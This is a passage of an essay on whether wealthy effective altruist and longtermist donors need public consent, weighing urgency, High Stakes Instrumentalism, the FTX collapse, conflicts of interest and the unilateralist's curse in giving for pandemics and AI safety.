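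Elected politicians thus made the final decisions on the laws, which supports the defenders' argument. Voters can also reject what a donor wants. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) reports that Bankman-Fried's political action committee spent $11 million supporting one candidate for Congress, who lost in the primary. By contrast, effective altruists lost control of OpenAI's board after a revolt by the company's staff and investors, and the public had no part in how they gained or lost their seats.

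### Berger and Reich on power and expression

The July 2026 debate returned to the basic question of whether donors owe the public a justification. Berger came to philanthropy after meeting Singer at college, and at GiveWell he advised people who gave hundreds or thousands of dollars a year. He sees large-scale giving as the same kind of activity, because donors large and small are trying to realise their own vision of a good world. He finds Reich's demand for public justification "almost imperial" and thinks it leaves too little room for individual freedom.

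Reich agreed that this described donors but denied that it justified their privileges. He asked why a wish to express one's moral convictions should entitle anyone to "tax subsidies, donor protection, perpetuity, and limited accountability". He recalled that Gates once watched a documentary about a social studies curriculum while exercising, liked it and decided to launch a pilot in American schools. Reich said he also has ideas about education when he exercises, but lacks the money to try them out on other people's children.

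Berger runs a large funder and was defending his own position in Asterisk, which that funder helps fund, but he still criticised the tax rules. He said a donor in the top bracket can receive a subsidy approaching 2 to 1, while taxpayers who don't itemise their deductions get nothing. He also said the treatment of appreciated shares and the general structure of deductions create large "plutocratic biases". A defender of private giving could therefore drop the case for the subsidy and still defend the right to give, which would strengthen the argument from free expression.

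Reich wants philanthropists to pay for long experiments that markets and politicians would not attempt, collect evidence on the results, and then ask elected bodies to adopt what works. He says philanthropy should "audition" for legitimacy. This lets donors spend first and seek consent later. The approach suits work on existential risk that produces something a legislature can examine, such as a test that detects dangerous abilities in an AI model. It is harder to apply when the intended result is that a catastrophe doesn't happen, because researchers can't show legislators that it would otherwise have occurred.

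The audition is also less fair if one donor pays for the experiment, the evaluation and the campaign for adoption, because legislators then hear mostly from people that donor funds. Reich sees part of this danger, and warned that the more philanthropists try to change public policy, the more they risk becoming a "plutocratic force". He also conceded that his framework was built for a single democracy and doesn't apply directly to global giving. This limit matters a great deal for existential risk, because no elected body represents everyone at risk.

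### What billionaires should do with the money instead

The political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings objects even to gifts that do good. In a Prindle Institute for Ethics interview, *Emma Saunders-Hastings* (2022), she said that donors gain control over matters on which citizens should have an equal say, and that recipients come under pressure to defer to donors about what is good for them. Her example of donor control is the Gates Foundation's offer of money to states applying for federal education grants if they could show that they shared its priorities, which let a rich man's preferences influence public schools without anyone having to be corrupt.

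Matthews asks what billionaires should do with their money instead of donating it to philanthropic causes. They could give it to the US Treasury, but such gifts can only go towards paying off the public debt, and critics almost never recommend them. They could also spend it on themselves. Matthews argues that if philanthropy harms democracy in ways that consumption doesn't, it would be better for billionaires to buy more yachts than to donate, a view he finds "impossible to swallow".

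Matthews also finds support in Saunders-Hastings's own book, *Private Virtues, Public Vices*. She praises Julius Rosenwald, who made his fortune at the retailer Sears and paid for schools for Black children in the segregated South, for providing a "stopgap" where government would not do what justice required. Matthews thinks the failure to prepare for pandemics may also be an injustice, so he sees no reason to admire Rosenwald but condemn donors who fund pandemic preparedness.

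Rosenwald's schools are a good precedent for helping people whom the political system shuts out. But parents in the South, unlike future people, could tell him whether they wanted the schools. Matthews also leaves out the option of giving money away with less control over how it is used. Saunders-Hastings suggests restricting the tax deduction to gifts without conditions. She doesn't want governments to take over everything, since they also ignore people. Her proposal would still leave donors with much influence, because someone who gives unconditionally to an AI safety institute has already chosen AI safety as the cause.

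Any general right to give also belongs to donors with worse judgement. *Are Billionaire Philanthropists Effective in their Altruism?*, a reply to Matthews on the forum, counts only four of about 3,028 billionaires as committed to giving on effective altruist principles. Alexander answers that philanthropy works like venture investing, so one Gates can make up for a hundred ineffective donors. This is plausible if the ineffective donors merely waste their money, but less reassuring in a field where a misguided donor could make a catastrophe more likely.

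The philosopher Christopher Freiman defends private giving against people who would rather put effort into political reform. In *Is Effective Altruism Anti-political?*, Freiman (2025) imagines children drowning in a lake while volunteers build a fence around it. A new volunteer should be a lifeguard, because one more lifeguard would save several children and one more builder would make no difference. This is sound advice for someone with $5,000 to give, but a billionaire might be able to fund an entire political reform.

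Freiman accepts that political work is sometimes the best use of money, and he recommends pandemic prevention. He says one of its attractions is that voters are unlikely to object, because they won't notice a slight increase in spending on it by a government that spends over $6 trillion a year. This is a drawback for anyone who thinks public decisions need public consent, because people can't consent to something they haven't noticed.

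### FTX and the people who depended on it

When Matthews defended the movement's billionaires in August 2022, he disclosed that Bankman-Fried's family foundation was helping to fund his section of Vox. The grant was $200,000, according to Vox's *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen* (2022). That November, Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, went bankrupt, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

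Bankman-Fried's crimes raise the question of who could have restrained him as a philanthropist, though they are no argument against honest donors. *The toxic ideology of longtermism* reports that MacAskill had known him since 2012 and advised the FTX Future Fund. The fund committed $14 million to MacAskill's main organisation, the Centre for Effective Altruism, and $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which MacAskill also advised. Some of the people best placed to question Bankman-Fried therefore belonged to organisations that stood to lose his money.

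Customers trying to withdraw their deposits brought Bankman-Fried down, and prosecutors followed. Both were responding to how he ran his business. If he had made his money honestly but given it away foolishly, neither would have had any reason to step in.

Vox called afterwards for "much stronger guardrails". The right guardrails depend partly on what outsiders can know. In a forum discussion of Thorstad's work, one commenter complained that critics speculate about donors' motives instead of arguing for better causes. Another replied that this standard suits academic philosophy, where readers can see the whole argument. Funders, the commenter said, often keep their reasons private, sometimes for good reason, as with research that might help someone make a biological weapon. Outsiders then have little to judge by except the donor's conflicts of interest.

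Donors could publish more of their reasons and help grantees find other funders without putting any grant to a vote. The new AI money makes such precautions more urgent. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth rises and falls with the value of OpenAI, so a group that depends on the foundation's grants could reduce its own budget by persuading regulators to slow the company down.

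## Whether urgency and high stakes justify acting without a vote

Someone who thinks donors usually need public consent might still make an exception for emergencies. If a dam is about to burst, a rich landowner can pay to evacuate the valley without calling a public meeting first. Longtermist donors can appeal to this exception only if consulting the public would take too long and the danger is serious enough to outweigh other people's claim to a say in the decision.

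### How much waiting would cost

MacAskill's case for urgency begins with economic growth. He writes in his book that the world economy hardly grew for the first 290,000 years of human existence, then grew by about 0.1 per cent a year once people farmed, and by about 3 per cent a year in recent decades. Even 2 per cent a year can't last, because after ten thousand years the economy would be 10^86 times larger. There are fewer than 10^67 atoms within ten thousand light years of Earth, so each atom would have to yield ten million trillion times what the whole world produces now.

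He concludes that people today live in a brief and unsettled period. He compares civilisation to a ball rolling over rough ground that will eventually settle in a valley. While the ball is still moving, a small push can change which valley it settles in, and because the whole world is now connected, a small group can give that push.

The calculation shows that rapid growth must end within some thousands of years, which doesn't establish that donors must act before the next election. If the image of the ball is accurate, everyone else also has a reason to want a say, because a push in the wrong direction would have equally lasting effects.

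The case for acting quickly is stronger for pandemics. In Publishers Weekly's *Future People Count* (2022), MacAskill said that longtermist researchers had been "sounding the alarm bell about pandemics since 2014". In *Will MacAskill of Effective Altruism Fame*, the podcaster Ferriss (2022) recalled that he and MacAskill had stressed pathogens more than any other existential risk in a 2015 conversation.

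They had no secret knowledge. *Pandemic series*, by a user called Anthony on the forecasting site Metaculus, asked whether a major natural pandemic would happen by 2026. The median forecast from 238 people was a 10 per cent chance. A politician who prepared for a danger that unlikely would probably have had nothing to show for it at the next election, whereas a donor could risk looking foolish.

COVID-19 proved the worry about pandemics right, but it did not prove that the spending worked. MacAskill told Ferriss that the movement had invested heavily in some kinds of pandemic preparedness and that this work was still at an early stage.

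The harm from waiting depends on how much risk the money would remove, which may be far less than the total risk. If the reduction of 0.1 percentage points that Shulman and Thornley assume for their programme came evenly over the decade, a four-year delay would forgo 0.04 points, or about 2 million lives on average, which is a very large loss to accept for the sake of a vote. But the programme could cost $40 billion a year. A donor with $1 billion a year would forgo perhaps 50,000 lives by waiting if benefits were proportional to spending, and more if the first projects were the best ones. All these figures assume that the programme would work, which is a guess.

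Alexander argues in *Against Against Billionaire Philanthropy* that donors needn't wait for the government to improve. He imagines a critic who tells a man feeding starving children to give his money to the Church of Scientology instead, and to try to reform the Church while he does so. Alexander doesn't think the government is as bad as Scientology, and he values attempts to reform the government. But he says thousands of well-funded organisations are already trying to change it in conflicting ways, and he sees no reason for people in need to wait until one side wins.

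This is a good answer to critics who want to tax the money away, but a weaker one to those who want donors to seek agreement before acting on everyone's behalf. Nobody has to obey the Church of Scientology, whereas even a bad government is how people who disagree settle the rules that bind them all. Unlike feeding children, some of what longtermist donors pay for is meant to bind people.

Berger advises spending faster for a different reason. He told Asterisk's audience that donors who already have money could fund work until the new AI fortunes arrive, and could build organisations able to use the larger sums. This is a reason to act before other donors do, but it doesn't address whether there is time to consult the public. Reich mentioned a reason closer to an emergency, which is that people who expect AI to bring abundance within ten or twenty years should give now because fewer causes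 may need charity afterwards. But that deadline comes from the donors' own forecast, which voters may not share.

MacAskill also sees a use for money later. In *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), a podcast from Forethought, the research group where he works, he and his colleague Mia Taylor discuss paying for AI labour during an "intelligence explosion", a period when AI systems would rapidly make one another more capable. Donors would need to have money left to do that, and while they hold it they have time to ask what other people think.

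### High Stakes Instrumentalism

Halstead argues that even people who value democracy for its own sake should accept undemocratic action when enough is at stake. His principle, High Stakes Instrumentalism, applies when a society could feasibly use either of two sets of political procedures. If every procedure in one set would produce high-stakes errors and those in the other would not, the society ought to choose from the second set because of its results, even if the procedures in it are undemocratic.

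Democratic theorists usually use "high-stakes errors" to mean violations of basic liberties or of the right to a minimum standard of living. Halstead cites Joshua Cohen, who lets the most fundamental requirements of justice override political equality, and Thomas Christiano, who judges democratic institutions partly by whether they protect liberal rights and an economic minimum. He found only one prominent philosopher who arguably rejected the principle, Jeremy Waldron, who accepted it a few years later. Halstead had made the same claim about democratic theorists in the journal *Ethical Theory and Moral Practice*. He thinks they accept the principle because they don't want majorities to trample on minorities, and he points out that many of them support the US Supreme Court.

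Halstead then applies this reasoning to philanthropy. Gates has far more influence than anyone else over how his money is used, which is undemocratic. But if American voters controlled the money, some of it would go to farm subsidies and wars, while Gates spends much of it on vaccines and health care for very poor people. Halstead concludes that the views of almost all democratic theorists imply that such philanthropy is morally required, provided the donor spends wisely. He doesn't extend this conclusion to gifts for concert halls, or to the Koch brothers' efforts to cast doubt on climate science.

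That proviso is a problem for Halstead's argument. The principle is about comparing procedures, and the procedure here is letting billionaires decide what to do with their fortunes. By his own account, it produces the Koch brothers' campaign as well as Gates's vaccines, so it doesn't avoid high-stakes errors. He could compare voting with a narrower procedure in which only wise billionaires decide, but someone would have to choose them. The Supreme Court example doesn't help him here, because elected politicians choose its judges and the judges publish their reasons.

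One reader pointed out in the comments that there are options between a billionaire's control and an open vote. For example, a law could reserve a fund for global health and let voters decide how to spend it. This is a serious objection, because the principle favours undemocratic procedures only if all the democratic ones would go badly wrong. A defender could reply that a legislature is unlikely to create a fund for a cause it neglects. That reply is reasonable for a refuge that would mainly help people not yet born, but weaker for AI safety, now that members of Congress are writing bills about it.

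Another reader suspected that some theorists care only about grave errors against fellow citizens, which would exclude a failure to fund vaccines for foreigners. Halstead answered that almost all of them accept at least limited duties to very poor people abroad. He added that if everyone affected by a decision should take part in it, then foreigners and a representative of future generations should have a say in American budgets. That is a good argument for a larger electorate, but it doesn't justify letting Gates decide on foreigners' behalf.

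The same reader asked whether the principle would also justify a utilitarian dictator who seized and redistributed wealth on a massive scale. Halstead's reply does not address this example, which is awkward for anyone defending billionaires because such a dictator would presumably seize their wealth first.

When a third reader asked how bad an error has to be, Halstead said that theorists draw the line vaguely and arbitrarily, and that he doubts anyone can do better. He explained that theories with no measure of how good or bad outcomes are provide no way to weigh a 10 per cent chance of violating one right against a 20 per cent chance of violating another.

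This admission weakens the case for acting on existential risk more than the case for acting on malaria. Without enough bed nets, children will certainly die. The estimates Shulman and Thornley use put the chance of a global catastrophe in the next decade at about 1.85 per cent, so a country that ignored the danger would probably escape it. High Stakes Instrumentalism is about errors that a procedure would produce, and here there would probably be no disaster to show that the procedure had erred.

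Halstead could answer that exposing people to such a risk is itself a grave error, just as leaving a nuclear reactor unguarded is an error even if nobody breaks in. That seems right. But he would then have to say how much risk is too much, which is the kind of comparison he says these theories can't support. And a donor who lowered the risk from 1.85 to 1.84 per cent would have made the error slightly smaller without avoiding it.

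### Who decides that there is an emergency

Emergency powers are safer when the people who use them don't also decide that there is an emergency, but longtermist donors often do both. In a 2021 paper discussed in the forum post *Democratising Risk*, Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp objected that a small, unrepresentative group defines existential risk and ranks the dangers. The definition matters because it is partly a value judgement. Nearly everyone would call human extinction a catastrophe, but whether humanity has lost its "potential" depends on what one thinks it should become. If humanity gave up advanced technology and lived contentedly for a million years, some people would consider that a terrible waste, while others would be glad to live in such a world. Cremer and Kemp also warned that this way of thinking could encourage dangerous countermeasures.

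In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, Porter and Gibbons argue that voters' ignorance and irrationality, together with politicians' incentive to favour quick results, give some reason to reject the view that justice requires democracy. They don't claim to know which system would handle existential risk best, and they recommend experimenting with several, so they are not endorsing rule by donors.

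Donors also choose many of the people who might correct them. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argues that the movement's money increasingly goes to effective altruists. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruists have become too entangled with the industry to restrain it, and too willing to let AI take charge of humanity's future. If researchers depend for their salaries on a donor who already believes in a danger, their agreement is weaker evidence that the danger is real, though neither charge shows that any particular grant was a mistake.

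MacAskill and Taylor suggest that philanthropists consider handing off much of their giving to others. This could reduce the bias if donors chose people who disagreed with them, though the donors would still choose who decides.

How much this matters depends on how far ahead the donor is looking. Reich's complaint about guesswork concerned bets on events centuries away. He was just as critical of funders who demand measurable results within a year, because he thinks philanthropy exists to fund long, risky experiments. A donor preparing for a pandemic in the 2030s can learn from past outbreaks, but nobody has comparable evidence about what will help people a thousand generations from now.

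### Trustees whom nobody appointed

MacAskill's idea that the living can act as trustees for future people seems to offer donors authority without a vote, but nobody appointed Moskovitz or Bankman-Fried to look after the future, and future people can't sue. In an ordinary trust, somebody normally appoints the trustee and sets out in writing what the trustee may do. Trustees have to keep accounts, they mustn't profit from the trust without permission, and a court can remove them. Courts can even appoint someone to speak for beneficiaries who are not yet born.

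MacAskill writes that "we" can act as trustees for future people, meaning everyone alive today. A bus driver in Ohio is then as much a trustee as Moskovitz, and it is hard to see why one of several billion trustees should act alone on behalf of the rest. The idea gives all of them a good reason to consider future people when they vote, spend or give.

Governments could instead appoint official trustees, such as a council for future generations. Gregory and Maheshwari argue in a post on the movement's forum that such institutions would displace democratic accountability if they were strong enough to protect future generations. Voters under pressure would cut programmes whose benefits they would never see, so a council would need permanent standing, decisions that are very hard to reverse, authority based on expertise, and protection from public opinion. It would also have to put future people's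 interests first whenever they conflicted with those of people alive today. One of their examples is a constitutional rule that only a 90 per cent majority could change AI safety protocols, so even if 89 per cent of citizens in 2075 thought the protocols were harmful, they could not change them.

Concern for the future may require less than the argument implies. MacAskill allows people to give extra weight to their contemporaries, and Shulman and Thornley's programme would need only ordinary budgets that a later Congress could cut. Gregory and Maheshwari accept that the stakes might justify giving up some democracy, and object only to calling the result democratic.

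Their target is state institutions, and private donors differ from these in ways that make them easier to defend in some respects and harder in others. A foundation resembles the council in that it can last forever, relies on its own experts and doesn't answer to voters. Unlike the council, it can't order anyone to do anything, and a legislature can outlaw what it funds. But a public constitution would at least have created the council, whereas anyone with enough money can create a foundation.

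### Monitoring, lobbying and irreversible steps

How far urgency excuses a donor therefore depends on what the donor does. Suppose first that a donor pays for disease monitoring. In WGBH's *How can we help humans thrive trillions of years from now* (2022), MacAskill described the Nucleic Acid Observatory, which scans the DNA in waste water for unfamiliar pathogens. The FTX Future Fund was helping to pay for such work. A few months' warning of a new disease could save a great many lives, and the project leaves other people free to decide how to respond. If the project proves useless, the donor has wasted some money and everyone else is about as well off as before.

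People may still reasonably worry about what else their sewage reveals, and a city that relies on a donor's monitoring could lose it suddenly, as FTX's bankruptcy showed in November 2022. But the donor can meet these concerns without a referendum by publishing the methods, getting permission from whoever runs the sewers and planning for a public agency to take over.

Some protective measures may be so cheap that they weaken the argument for bypassing voters. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, whose biosecurity programme at Open Philanthropy had given out hundreds of millions of dollars, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that MacAskill co-founded, that philanthropists might be able to protect entire countries. He estimated that protecting Norway would cost about $50 million, or roughly $9 a person. Few Norwegians would complain if a donor paid, but if $9 a person really would end pandemics in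 Norway, the donor should also be able to persuade its parliament.

Now suppose the donor pays for lobbying for an AI law. The legislature still votes, so the donor isn't strictly acting without a vote, and a later legislature can repeal the law. If AI companies are lobbying on the other side, the donor's money may make the debate fairer. But the law will also bind people who had no lobbyist, and urgency is a poor excuse for rushing legislators, because they depend especially on whoever has a draft ready when they act in haste. Porter and Gibbons list the capture of politicians by powerful interests among democracy's defects, and a donor who exploits that defect can't easily use it to justify stepping in.

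The donor's interests matter more here than in the monitoring case. Someone whose fortune consists of shares in one AI company could gain or lose billions from the law, and a trustee in that position would normally have to step aside. The donor should at least disclose the shares and the lobbying. Lobbying for a law that later majorities could hardly change would be much harder to defend, because it would use private money to create the kind of institution Gregory and Maheshwari describe.

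Finally, suppose a donor is convinced that a terrible pandemic is coming and secretly releases a vaccine designed to spread from person to person. Nobody can refuse the vaccine or recall it if it mutates. The argument from high stakes seems strongest here because the potential benefit is enormous, but the possible harm is just as large, and the only safeguard against it is the donor's confidence.

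Having many independent funders protects a society when one of them backs a bad school or a useless drug, but it increases the danger when any one of them can do harm that the others can't undo. Suppose ten donors could each release a vaccine that would prove disastrous, and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. There would be a 40 per cent chance that at least one of them released it. The most optimistic donor would decide for everyone, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

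A defender could reply that extinction is also irreversible, so waiting is risky too. If the pandemic were certain, only days away and sure to kill everyone, and no government could act, most people would probably forgive the donor who released the vaccine. But evidence that strong would usually convince governments too. A donor who has failed to convince any of them has reason to recheck the evidence before doing something irreversible.
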